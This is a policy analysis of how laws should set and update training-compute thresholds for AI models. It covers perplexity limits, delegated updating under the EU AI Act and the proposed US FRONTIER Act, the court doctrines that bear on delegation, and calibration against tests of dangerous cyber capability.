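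Pachocki published scores for OpenAI's models on a fixed sample of company code kept out of their training data, according to the Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. Strong abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics appeared below 0.8, and a model at about 0.76 began solving open mathematical problems. Pachocki expects further major abilities at around 0.68 to 0.70 but doesn't know what they will be.

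He wants developers to agree not to cross certain limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, until they can monitor AI behaviour better. This would restrict development itself, a much heavier consequence than the reports and audits that current thresholds trigger. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*, he named neither a first limit nor a date. A legislature could use perplexity to impose lighter duties on every model that scores below a set level.

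The most serious weakness, which Pachocki acknowledges, is that perplexity misses progress made after pre-training. The blogger thezvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores, although they came out almost three years apart. GPT-5 came out between them, and on Ho's capability scale, matching GPT-5 with GPT-4's methods would have taken about 500 times GPT-4's compute. A law based on perplexity would have treated GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 as nearly equal. Anthropic's Kaplan found the same problem when he compared GPT-4.5 with the more capable o3. OpenAI's scores have improved quickly again since GPT-5.3, so perplexity may be more informative now than in 2024 or 2025, but this may not last.

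Scores from different companies are also hard to compare, because companies split text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a document equally well. One uses tokens that average 4 bytes of text and has a loss of 0.80 per token, or 0.20 per byte. The other uses tokens that average 3.2 bytes, so the same loss per byte comes to only 0.64 per token. If the law covered models with a loss below 0.70 per token, it would cover the second model but not the first. thezvi quotes a suggestion from Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, to measure loss per byte instead.

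Microsoft reported a score of 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model, close to that of the base model for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The scores are directly comparable because Microsoft uses OpenAI's tokens and had permission to use OpenAI's test. Suleyman called this access a special case. A regulator would need its own test and would have to keep it secret, since developers could train on a published one. The choice of text would also matter. Pachocki notes that the ability to predict code is a poor guide to how capable GPT-2 and GPT-3 were, given what OpenAI trained them on.

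It is also unclear how much perplexity explains, because many other things have improved along with abilities and scores. thezvi doubts that the lower score necessarily caused the jump in mathematics, and no one predicted which ability would appear at which score. A legislature that chose 0.70 today would have little more evidence of danger at that exact level than there was for 10^26 FLOP when the executive order set that threshold.

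Unlike a set yearly cut, a limit on perplexity would keep up with a sudden jump in algorithmic efficiency. Pachocki thinks AI systems could make a rush of fundamental discoveries about pre-training as early as 2027. If those discoveries cut the compute needed by a factor of 100 in one year, a threshold that falls threefold a year would end that year about 33 times too high. A perplexity limit would cover the new models as soon as their scores fell below it. It could therefore be a useful second trigger alongside a falling compute threshold, provided regulators find a test that companies can't influence.

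### Correcting the formula

Heim and Koessler would let regulators change even a threshold that moves automatically. An automatic formula doesn't account for better defences, or for test results showing that models of a certain size are harmless. Corrections also keep errors from compounding for long. Suppose the statute lowers the threshold threefold each year and an official can reset it every two years. If efficiency actually improves between 1.5-fold and sixfold a year, the threshold would be at most four times too high or too low before each reset. If the official did nothing, the threshold would keep falling on schedule.

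## Letting a regulator move the threshold

An automatic formula changes the threshold on schedule, regardless of what tests of new models show. If a legislature wants someone to weigh that evidence, it can let a regulator change the threshold, which is called delegated updating. The EU's AI Act works this way, and South Korea's government can change its threshold by amending a decree. California's SB 53 doesn't delegate updating, because its yearly review only produces recommendations.

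### What a regulator adds

Suppose an agency tests twenty models trained with 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP and finds that none could help an amateur make a weapon. It could raise the threshold and spend its time on larger models. If one model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP could give that help, the agency could lower the threshold to cover others like it. A threshold indexed to fall by a factor of three each year would fall by the same amount in both cases. The agency could also consider better defences when it sets the threshold.

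A regulator can change the measure as well as the threshold, if the law allows it. For a distilled model, it could start counting the compute used to train the larger model it was distilled from, or it could add a capability test as a second trigger. The US Commerce Department made a similar change in 2006, when it replaced its outdated measure of computer speed.

Agencies can also act faster than legislatures. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* warns that slow updates have made legal definitions of other new technologies useless, or even counterproductive. American presidents changed the licence threshold for computer exports more often than Congress could have, but always in the direction the industry wanted, so their record is weak evidence that an agency would be as quick to lower a threshold and bring more companies under the law.

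### Drafting the delegation

The drafter first has to choose between giving the regulator a duty to move the threshold and giving it only the power to do so. The AI Act makes this choice in several ways, two of them in provisions from the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July.

| Provision | Instruction to the European Commission | If the Commission does nothing |
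|---|---|---|
| Article 30(2), codes for types of AI system | It may update the list | It breaks no duty |
| Article 51(3), compute threshold | It must amend the number "when necessary" | It breaks a duty only if a change was necessary |
| Article 2(13), overlaps with product safety law | It must act by 2 August 2027 | It misses a legal deadline |

A deadline makes inaction much easier to challenge, but it doesn't by itself produce a prompt decision. An EU law on pesticides and disinfectants required the European Commission to define hormone-disrupting chemicals by December 2013. The Commission missed the date, Sweden sued, and in December 2015 the EU's General Court ruled that the Commission had unlawfully failed to act. The Commission still didn't adopt the definition until September 2017.

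The criteria matter as much as the duty because they determine whether the threshold tracks a fixed level of danger or the frontier, and so whether the regulator should lower or raise it. The clause should also allow changes in both directions, unless the legislature is sure it will only ever need one.

A limit on the size of each change protects companies from a sudden shift, but it has to leave room for efficiency gains between reviews. If reviews take place every two years, a regulator needs to be able to divide the threshold by 9 to keep up with threefold yearly gains and by 36 to keep up with sixfold gains. If the regulator could only divide it by 3 at each review, the threshold would be 27 times too high after three reviews at the slower rate.

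The legislature could let the regulator change the threshold temporarily in an emergency without going through the full procedure. Under American drug law, the Attorney General can place a dangerous new substance under the strictest controls after 30 days' notice. These controls last two years, with an extension of at most one more, while officials go through the ordinary process. An AI regulator could similarly lower the threshold soon after a serious incident involving a model below it. The old threshold would return unless the regulator completed a normal rulemaking in time.

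Finally, the legislature can keep a veto. This gives elected representatives the final decision on who has legal duties, but it adds another delay and gives companies another chance to lobby.

### The European procedure

Article 51(3) tells the Commission to amend the threshold by delegated act. This is a binding measure that the Commission adopts itself, within limits set by the original law. Under Article 97 and the EU's general rules for such acts, the procedure has five steps:

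1. The Commission decides that a change is necessary and drafts the act.
2. It consults experts from the member states and normally publishes the draft for four weeks of public comment.
3. It adopts the act and sends it to the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the national governments.
4. Parliament and the Council have three months to object, and either can extend the period by another three.
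5. If neither objects, the act enters into force.

Parliament can object to a new threshold only by a majority of all its members, and the Council only by a qualified majority. A qualified majority requires the support of most member states, so a few governments couldn't block the threshold alone. Neither institution can amend it. Either can also revoke the delegation, which runs for five years from 1 August 2024 and renews automatically unless one of them opposes the renewal.

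This final check takes little time. If the compute needed for a capability falls threefold a year, it falls by a factor of 1.3 during a three-month objection period and 1.7 during a six-month one. At sixfold a year, the factors are 1.6 and 2.4. If the Commission starts this procedure, it can therefore complete it without falling far behind efficiency gains.

The harder problem is choosing the number. EU negotiators settled on 10^25 FLOP in December 2023. If methods have improved threefold a year since then, a threshold tied to the same level of danger would fall to about 3.7 × 10^23 by December 2026. But the Act's wording fits a threshold that follows the most advanced models. If the largest recent run used 3 × 10^27 FLOP and was a year old, a threshold that also covered rivals using newer methods to match it would be about 10^27, or 2,700 times the first figure. A higher threshold could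 also miss models from efficient developers. Even a tenfold increase, to 10^26, would exclude most of Anthropic's 2026 models, which took less compute than that, and the Commission would have to use its separate power to designate individual models to cover them.

### What the Commission has done

The Commission has considered changing the threshold but hasn't committed to doing so. In *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, Bertuzzi (2025) reported for the regulatory news service MLex that the Commission planned to brief member states at the 18 September 2025 meeting of the European AI Board, where national governments are represented. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their companies. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher who has warned of catastrophic risks, was among the experts who supported a revision and a mechanism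 for rebuttal.

These positions are partly compatible. A government that wants to help a national company and a researcher who wants the law to single out the riskiest models can both favour revising the threshold. They may still disagree about where to set it, because a company's wish for lighter duties is not evidence that its models are safe.

According to the same report, the Commission preferred to keep the threshold separate from its wider effort to simplify EU digital rules. It could do so because changing the threshold by delegated act doesn't require a new law. The Digital Omnibus, which came out of that effort, entered into force on 27 July 2026, and the consolidated text of Article 51 from that month still has the 10^25 threshold.

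By April 2026, Bertuzzi (2026) was calling the threshold outdated in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*. Tens of models were likely to pass it in the following months, and experts and governments had urged the Commission to update it, but the Commission had not committed to doing so. There is no sign that it had adopted a new threshold by December 2026. The threshold now matters more to companies because the Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models since 2 August, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

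If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, it would have fallen nearly fourfold between the planned briefing and the start of December 2026. If it falls sixfold a year, the drop would have been almost ninefold. Much less of this drift would occur during the objection period, even with its extension. The European experience so far suggests that a duty to act "when necessary" isn't enough to make a regulator act, though the Commission may have had good reasons to wait. It was preparing to enforce the rules for the first time, and changing the threshold just before enforcement began would have unsettled the companies preparing to comply.

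### American designs before 2026

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 set a provisional threshold of 10^26. *The Role of Compute Thresholds* explains that the order directed the Secretary of Commerce to define the technical conditions for reporting and update them "as needed on a regular basis". The provisional threshold applied until the Secretary defined those conditions.

The Commerce Department published a proposed reporting rule on 11 September 2024, more than ten months after the order. If algorithmic efficiency was tripling each year, the compute needed to reach a given capability had fallen by a factor of 2.6 by then, or by 4.7 if efficiency was growing sixfold. The department hadn't finished the rule when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A president can delegate power quickly by executive order, but a new president can cancel the delegation just as quickly.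 A statute would have given the department's power a firmer basis.

California's SB 1047 would have created a similar power by statute. An early version gave it to a new Frontier Model Division. The version that Governor Newsom vetoed in September 2024 gave it to the Government Operations Agency, with regulations subject to approval by a new Board of Frontier Models. The agency would have had to update the thresholds by January 2027 and every year after, so that they covered models posing a significant risk of critical harm. If it issued no regulation, the original 10^26 threshold would have stayed in force.

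The agency could have lowered the compute threshold, but this would have had almost no effect because SB 1047 covered a newly trained model only if the computing power also cost more than $100 million. At the 2027 price implied by Heim and Koessler's figures, about $26 million for 10^26 FLOP, $100 million buys about 3.8 × 10^26 FLOP. Models trained with less than that would have cost too little to qualify, so lowering the threshold to 10^25 in 2027 would have brought in hardly any new models. A legislature that lets an agency change one condition has to check whether another, fixed condition will cancel the effect.

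The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, took a stricter approach in its model legislation, the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024, which required permits in its higher compute tier. An agency that moves the upper boundary of such a law decides who needs government permission to train a model, so it is reasonable to require more evidence and a stronger legislative check than for a change in who must register. The group also favoured a fast-track exemption for models that met the definition but were clearly harmless, which would reduce the harm from setting a boundary too low.

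### The FRONTIER Act

In July 2026, Representatives Obernolte and Trahan turned the core of their draft Great American AI Act into a bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The bill would keep the threshold of 10^26 operations but let a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security change it. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes three tiers of developer, where each higher tier has all the duties of the tier below.

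| Tier | Conditions, besides training a model above 10^26 | Main additional duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | None | Transparency reports and incident reports |
| Large frontier developer | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years | A published safety framework and yearly compliance audits |
| Very large frontier developer | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending over three years | Continuing assessment by a licensed verification organisation |

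The compute threshold determines who enters any of these tiers. It also limits the bill's emergency power, under which the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a frontier model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A dangerous model trained with 8 × 10^25 operations wouldn't count as a frontier model, so the Secretary couldn't use this power to suspend it.

Section 3(f) of the bill, as introduced, lets the Under Secretary "by regulation increase" the compute, revenue and spending thresholds, but gives no power to reduce them. According to TheZvi in *AI #179 Part 2*, the first analysis he saw called the bill awful because the regulator could move the thresholds. Critics worried that a hostile government might use that power against developers of open models, but the introduced text doesn't support the fear that lowering a threshold would bring new developers under the law.

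The section's criteria fit poorly with this restriction. The Under Secretary must set each threshold at the level that best covers the models and developers that pose catastrophic risk and leaves out the rest. The factors to consider include advances in algorithmic efficiency, which are the main reason a smaller model might become dangerous. Yet if the evidence showed that the right threshold was 10^25, the Under Secretary could not adopt it. And on a literal reading, if the Under Secretary raised the threshold to 10^27 and tests later showed this to be a mistake, only Congress could lower it again.

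The Under Secretary must review the thresholds at least every two years and publish the result with its basis. But the review only has to determine whether an increase is warranted, so the Under Secretary could conclude that it isn't without discussing whether the number was already too high. Any change would take effect at least 180 days after the final rule. That delay makes sense when companies need to prepare for new duties, but an increase would only remove duties.

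Several supporters of the bill have asked for this clause to change. Daniel King, a researcher at the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, wants the Under Secretary to be able to raise or lower the threshold, because the most advanced developer might start using less compute than its rivals. He would also let a high score on a government-approved benchmark bring a model under the law. The Canary Institute's *Congress moves at tech pace* (2026) proposes letting the Under Secretary lower the threshold instead of raising it. King's version is better, because tests may show that some models above the threshold are harmless.

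A one-way power matters more if states can't act on their own. The bill would stop states from imposing new duties on developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. A state that wanted those duties to apply from 10^25 might have to wait for Congress. Several analysts say the bill would displace state laws before the federal system was ready, according to Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls*.

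The bill may not pass in its current form. It went to two House committees in July, and unpassed bills lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, cite a Politico report that Trahan is reworking the bill and may go ahead without Obernolte. The new version would override only state laws less strict than the federal one, which might allow a state to keep a lower threshold. The roundup doesn't mention any change to the regulator's power to move the federal threshold.

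| Design | Who changes the number | Duty or power | Direction | Required timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | European Commission | Duty, when necessary | Either | None |
| Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | Secretary of Commerce | Duty, as needed | Either | "Regular", with no interval |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | State agency, with a board's approval | Duty | Either | Yearly from 2027 |
| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | Under Secretary of Commerce | Power, with a duty to review | Up only | Review every two years |

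None of these designs changes the number if the regulator fails to act.

### What American courts would examine

A federal agency normally has to change a rule through notice and comment. It publishes a proposal, invites the public to respond, answers the significant objections and issues a final rule with its reasons. The FRONTIER Act would require this procedure for every regulation issued under it. Congress could speed up the process by expressly authorising interim rules, as *The Role of Compute Thresholds* suggests, so that a new threshold could take effect before the agency collected comments.

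Companies can then challenge the rule in court. Until 2024, judges generally accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law under the *Chevron* doctrine. The Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, and judges must now decide for themselves what a law means. If a statute set the threshold at 10^26 operations, an agency that reinterpreted "frontier model" to cover a model trained with 8 × 10^25 would therefore have a weak case.

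But *Loper Bright* also recognises that a law can expressly give an agency discretion. If Congress authorised the Under Secretary to set the threshold at the level best suited to catastrophic risk, a court would review the new number rather than pick its own. It would check that the number was within that authority and that the agency had considered the evidence, explained its choice and responded to serious alternatives.

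This test would still be demanding, because estimates of efficiency gains differ widely. An agency that assumed tenfold yearly gains would have to explain why it rejected an estimate of threefold. But it wouldn't have to prove that danger begins exactly at the new threshold. LawAI, a legal research institute, notes more generally that the characteristics laws regulate seldom change sharply at one number, and that governments set thresholds in other fields anyway.

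The nondelegation doctrine, which limits how much lawmaking power Congress can give away, is a smaller obstacle. It requires Congress to give the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. The Supreme Court has found that a law failed this test only twice, both times in 1935, and it rejected another such challenge in 2025 in *FCC v. Consumers' Research*. In *Whitman v. American Trucking Associations* (2001), it upheld a law that required the Environmental Protection Agency to set air-quality standards at the level needed to protect public health, even though the law didn't specify how much pollution was too much. A clause that defined catastrophic risk and required a regulator to cover models posing it would probably pass under these precedents. But some justices want a stricter rule, so a drafter has good reason to include clear criteria and a limit on each change.

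Congress can't copy the European veto, which lets one institution block a change. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court held that Congress can overturn an executive decision only by passing a measure through both houses and presenting it to the President. Congress could instead require the regulator to report a new threshold and wait before applying it, as it did with computer exports, so that Congress has time to pass a law against the change.

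Courts can also make an inactive agency act, but mainly when the law requires a specific action. A judge could order an overdue review, but would find it much harder to make the Under Secretary use a discretionary power, and could not make the Under Secretary lower a threshold that the statute only allows to rise.

### What twelve months of procedure costs

If Congress amended the bill to let the threshold fall, the Under Secretary might need two months to draft a proposal, two to receive comments and two to answer them. With the 180-day wait, the change would take about twelve months. Many federal rules take longer, and a court could suspend this one while it heard a challenge.

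If the regulator sets the threshold using the compute needed at the start of the procedure, the threshold will already be out of date when it takes effect. If the next change comes two years later, the error will keep growing until then.

| Time since the procedure began | Threshold too high, at threefold a year | Threshold too high, at sixfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months (new number takes effect) | 3 times | 6 times |
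| 24 months | 9 times | 36 times |
| 36 months (next number takes effect) | 27 times | 216 times |

The regulator can avoid much of this by aiming at the middle of the period in which the number will apply. If N is the compute needed when the procedure begins, d is the length of the procedure in years, r is the time between changes and g is the yearly efficiency gain, then

new threshold = N ÷ g^(d + r/2)

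If the procedure takes one year, changes are two years apart, and algorithmic efficiency triples each year, the regulator would divide N by 9. For an N of 10^25, the new threshold would be 1.1 × 10^24. It would be three times too low when it takes effect and three times too high two years later, when a threshold of N would be 27 times too high. If efficiency rose sixfold each year, the regulator would divide N by 36, and the threshold would be at most six times too low or too high.

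This depends on a forecast of efficiency gains. If the regulator assumes threefold gains a year and the true rate is sixfold, the threshold will be 1.5 times too low when it takes effect but 24 times too high two years later. Changing the threshold more often would limit the error. An interim rule that took three months to adopt would also reduce the drift during the procedure to a factor of 1.3 at threefold gains or 1.6 at sixfold, though companies would have less time to prepare.

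### Inaction, lobbying and uncertainty

Judging by the European record, the most serious objection to delegation is that the regulator may not act. It may have too little money or too few experts, or may prefer to avoid a dispute. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on LessWrong, points out that the bill creates the Under Secretary's post in one line of its definitions, without authorising any funds or special hiring powers. The earlier draft would have authorised $100 million a year for a different office to do most of the same work. The new office would also have to write several sets of regulations within 180 days, so a review of the threshold could easily come last.

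Required reviews help to some extent. *The Role of Compute Thresholds* cites a survey of federal agencies done for the Administrative Conference of the United States, a body that studies government procedure. All the agencies said that periodic reviews had improved their rules at least some of the time, and they were more likely to carry out reviews when the interval between them was clear. The finding about improvement is the weaker of the two because the agencies were judging their own work. Neither finding shows that reviews lead to timely changes.

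Companies lobby legislatures too, but with an agency they may have fewer people to persuade. The companies above a threshold know what they would gain from a higher one, while the people a dangerous model might harm have little reason to follow a technical rulemaking. The American export agencies relied on the computer industry for much of their evidence, and France and Germany have pressed the Commission on behalf of their firms. The Under Secretary would also answer to a Secretary of Commerce appointed by the President. Congress may struggle to create a more independent regulator, because a Supreme Court decision in June 2026 ended removal protections for agency officials, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*.

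A legislature can address this by requiring the regulator to publish its estimate of efficiency gains, its test results and its contacts with companies, and by having an outside auditor assess them before the threshold changes. The FRONTIER Act already requires Congress's auditor to report every year on the independence of the verification organisations, and that report could also cover the threshold. An auditor's criticism didn't stop the export thresholds from rising, so the law should also prevent an increase from taking effect until the regulator has answered the auditor's findings.

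For developers, the main drawback of letting a regulator move the threshold is uncertainty, since it could drop in the middle of a training run. The law can prevent this by holding each model to the threshold in force when its training began. Limiting how far each review can lower the threshold would help developers plan further ahead. If the threshold is 10^26 and the limit is tenfold, the next review can't bring a model below 10^25 under the law. Developers would have less certainty than with a fixed threshold, but enough to plan most training runs.

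None of these measures works if the regulator still does nothing. A legislature can address that by writing a default change into the law. For example, the threshold might fall by a factor of nine every two years unless the regulator published a different number, with reasons, by a set date. Two missed reviews would lower a threshold of 10^26 FLOP to about 1.2 × 10^24. Companies that wanted a higher number would have a reason to help the regulator finish its work on time. If a court struck down the regulator's number, the default would apply. The legislature would have chosen the default itself, which also weakens the nondelegation objection.

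The default could bring many harmless models under the law if the regulator did nothing for years. Like any falling index, it therefore needs a minimum, and it suits light duties better than audits or permits. With those limits, a default lets the regulator correct the threshold when it has better evidence, but the whole system doesn't depend on those corrections.

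## Checking the boundary against measured capabilities

To replace a default threshold with a better one, a regulator needs to know how much training compute a dangerous capability now takes. It can find out by calibration, which means testing models for the capability and comparing the results with the compute used to train them. Regulators in 2026 lack most of the data for this.

### A procedure for calibration

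The regulator would work through six steps:

1. Name the dangerous capability and choose a test and a pass mark. "Good at hacking" is too vague to test, but "takes over a simulated company network in at least half of its attempts" is specific enough.
2. Test models above and below the current threshold, with the same tools and the same limit on inference compute.
3. Establish each model's training compute, counted as the law counts it.
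4. Find the least compute used by any model that passed.
5. Divide that figure by a margin large enough to cover efficiency gains until the next calibration takes effect.
6. Repeat on a fixed schedule, and sooner if a model passes with less compute than any before it.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* recommends calibrating the threshold against a broad range of abilities, because tests for particular dangers miss dangers nobody has thought of. It also recommends a substantial safety margin until tests become more precise. Broad tests suit a law aimed at unknown risks, but if the law names a harm, such as a cyberattack, a regulator could more easily defend a threshold based on a test for that harm.

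The next table uses invented figures to show how the procedure works. Twelve models each make 20 attempts to take over a simulated network, and the regulator treats a model as dangerous if it succeeds at least 10 times.

| Model (invented) | Training compute (FLOP) | Successes in 20 attempts | Dangerous? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 × 10^26 | 18 | Yes |
| B | 1.2 × 10^26 | 7 | No |
| C | 9 × 10^25 | 16 | Yes |
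| D | 6 × 10^25 | 12 | Yes |
| E | 5 × 10^25 | 4 | No |
| F | 3 × 10^25 | 13 | Yes |
| G | 2 × 10^25 | 3 | No |
| H | 1.5 × 10^25 | 11 | Yes |
| I | 8 × 10^24 | 5 | No |
| J | 6 × 10^24 | 2 | No |
| K | 4 × 10^24 | 1 | No |
| L | 2 × 10^24 | 0 | No |

Of the models that passed, Model H used the least compute, 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP. If the next calibration takes effect in a year and efficiency improves threefold by then, the margin should be three, and dividing by it gives a threshold of 5 × 10^24 FLOP. The regulator can compare this with the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP.

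| Threshold (FLOP) | Models covered | Dangerous models missed | Harmless models covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | 2 | 4 (C, D, F, H) | 1 (B) |
| 5 × 10^24 | 10 | 0 | 5 (B, E, G, I, J) |

The lower threshold catches four more dangerous models and covers four more harmless ones, which is a good trade when the duties are light.

A threshold of 10^25 would do better than either on the day of the test, since it misses no dangerous models and covers only three harmless ones. But model H's compute is only 1.5 times that threshold, and threefold yearly gains in algorithmic efficiency would bring an equally capable model below it in less than five months.

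The result depends heavily on model H. With 11 successes in 20 attempts, its true success rate could be anywhere from about 34% to 74%, so it might not belong among the dangerous models. Without it, the least compute used by any dangerous model would be model F's 3 × 10^25, and the threshold would double to 10^25. The regulator should test the passing model that used the least compute many more times before basing the threshold on it.

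The estimated boundary could also be too high, because somebody may have trained a dangerous model with less compute than Model H's 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, and the regulator never tested it. This is why the second step includes models below the threshold. A regulator that tested only models above 10^26 FLOP would have tested A and B, found that A was dangerous, and divided A's compute by three to get a threshold of 6.7 × 10^25 FLOP. That threshold would still miss three of the five dangerous models.

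### Missing compute totals and test results

The third step is the hardest because developers of closed models seldom publish their training compute. Epoch AI's May 2026 table of capability scores and training compute has no compute figures for the leading closed models of 2026, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. It labels its estimates for two 2025 models, GPT-5 and Grok 4, as speculative. Anthropic's disclosure gives an upper limit on compute for most of its 2026 models but no totals. The best-documented models are open-weight ones, whose parameters anyone can download, but they are usually behind the frontier.

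Published tests of dangerous capabilities cover few of these lower-compute models. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports results for two open-weight models, DeepSeek V4-Pro and GLM-5.2. Epoch AI estimates that V4-Pro took 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP to train, 3% below the European threshold. Epoch AI's table has no compute figure for GLM-5.2, the more capable of the two at hacking, which came out after the table was compiled. It also has none for GLM-5 or GLM-5.1.

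V4-Pro's results also depend heavily on the choice of test. On 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting flaws in websites, it did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, a leading closed model released five months earlier. AISI also tested the models on "The Last Ones", a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. V4-Pro did worse on this test than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a weaker model released seven months before it. If the regulator set its pass mark at the level of Opus 4.5, V4-Pro would pass the first test and fail the second. The pass would suggest a threshold below 10^25 FLOP, but the failure would not help the regulator decide where to set it.

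Tools and inference compute can also change the result. AISI allowed five attempts at each short task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt, and allowed 100 million tokens for each run of the network attack. It thinks its results slightly understate what the open models can do, because it didn't tune its set-up to them. In the invented example, suppose doubling the token limit raised model I from 5 successes to 10. The least compute would fall from 1.5 × 10^25 to 8 × 10^24 FLOP, and the threshold from 5 × 10^24 to 2.7 × 10^24, even though nobody had trained a new model.

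An equal token limit also favours expensive models. By AISI's estimates, a full run of the network attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with V4-Pro, so an attacker with $85 could make 71 attempts with V4-Pro. A regulator should test models at equal cost as well as with equal token limits to find out what attackers could do.

### Reporting and sampling below the threshold

A legislature could fill many of these gaps by requiring a short confidential report on every model above a lower threshold, such as a tenth of the main one. The report would list the training date, the compute used at each stage, any larger model used for distillation, and the model's scores on a standard set of tests. The regulator could then compare capability with compute without imposing audits or risk plans on small developers.

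The EU already has part of this. Most providers of general-purpose models, including those below 10^25 FLOP, must record their training compute and give the figure to the AI Office on request. The main exemption is for open-source models, whose compute outsiders can often estimate. On 29 August 2026, the office sent its first formal requests for information, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. One set covered safety, security and outside evaluations, and the other copyright and training data. If the answers are insufficient, the office can evaluate a model itself.

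If the regulator relied only on reports, it would depend on tests that developers ran on their own models. It could check those results by testing a random sample of models below the threshold. The sample would also show roughly how many dangerous models the threshold misses, but it would have to be large. If the regulator tested 30 models and found none dangerous, nearly one in ten of the models below the threshold could still be dangerous, at 95% confidence.

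To find the dangerous model trained with the least compute, the regulator would do better to test models with unusually high benchmark scores for their compute, and models distilled from very capable ones. Running the tests needn't cost much. At AISI's prices, ten runs of the network attack would cost about $850 with Opus 4.5 and $12 with V4-Pro, though building such a test and interpreting the results takes expert staff. The regulator can download open models without permission, but needs the developer's cooperation or a legal power to test a closed model that isn't on sale.

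### How soon open models catch up

Until regulators have such data, the best public evidence on how capabilities spread comes from comparing open models with closed ones. Epoch AI estimates that the best open models of early 2026 were on average four months behind. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it found the most recent date on which the leading model wasn't clearly better than that day's best open model. It counted the open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of resampled versions of the benchmark data.

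That rule is generous. If the open model's own estimated score has to be higher, the lag is six months, which is closer to what most people would mean by catching up. Even six months may be too short, because some developers tune their models to public benchmarks. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on LessWrong, finds that the gap is almost twice as large on private benchmarks as on public ones. The post notes that the private results may exaggerate the gap, since testers often run open models through outside companies that may serve degraded versions.

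AISI estimates that open models lag closed ones by four to seven months on cyberattacks. GLM-5.2 matched the best closed models from four months earlier on the short tasks, and a model nearly seven months older on the network attack. AISI gives the network attack result less weight because it has fewer tests of that kind. In 2025, its internal tests found a lag of six to ten months. Epoch AI's estimate of the general lag rose slightly, from three months for the period up to October 2025 to four in 2026, so it isn't clear that open models are catching up faster overall.

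AISI also warns against assuming that open models will match the newest closed models as quickly as they matched earlier ones. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI had seen. Later, AISI and its American counterpart tested whether Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, could turn known flaws in the Chrome browser into working attacks. Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but was far behind the leading American models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Open models may therefore take longer to match the most dangerous abilities than they took to match earlier ones.

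### Why a lag in time is not a ratio of compute

A regulator can't work out how far to lower a threshold from a four-month lag alone. If efficiency improves threefold a year, four months of progress reduces the compute needed by a factor of only 3^(4/12), or about 1.4. But open models have often matched closed ones using far less compute than that implies. The table pairs closed and open models with similar scores, using Epoch AI's estimates.

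| Closed model | Score | Compute (FLOP) | Open model | Score | Compute (FLOP) | Lag | Ratio of compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | 142.0 | 3.3 × 10^25 | DeepSeek-R1, May 2025 version | 142.2 | 4.0 × 10^24 | 3 months | 8 |
| Grok 4, July 2025 | 147.4 | 5.0 × 10^26 | DeepSeek-V3.2, December 2025 | 146.5 | 4.2 × 10^24 | 5 months | 119 |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 150.0 | 6.6 × 10^25 | Kimi K2.5, January 2026 | 148.2 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 6 months | 11 |

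The lags behind Grok 4 and GPT-5 differ by about a month, but the ratios differ tenfold. Much of this difference arises because Grok 4, the model DeepSeek was catching up with, took an unusually large amount of compute to train. GPT-5 came out a month later and scored higher with about an eighth as much. The compute estimates for both closed models are also uncertain, and distillation may have lowered the open models' totals.

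A lag also depends on factors other than efficiency, such as how long a company waits before releasing a model and how soon its rivals can buy enough chips. If a rival took a year to match a model but used the same amount of compute, the lag would be a year and the ratio would be one.

All three open models in the table were trained with less than 10^25 FLOP, so the European threshold, which is set at that level, would have covered the closed models and missed every open model that matched them. The general benchmark scores show that models below the threshold can reach a capability within a few months of its first appearing above it, though they don't show that any of these models was dangerous.

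Estimates of the lag are more useful for deciding when to calibrate. If a closed model first passes the test in January and open models are four months behind, anyone may be able to download a model with the same capability in May, eight months before a yearly calibration the following January. The developer of an open model can't withdraw it, and users can remove its safeguards. A regulator should therefore recalibrate as soon as any model passes, while only a few companies have the capability.

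### Correcting the threshold one model at a time

Even a well-calibrated threshold will put some models on the wrong side. Under the EU AI Act, the European Commission can correct this for models below 10^25 FLOP by designating them, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. Providers of models above 10^25 FLOP can rebut the classification.

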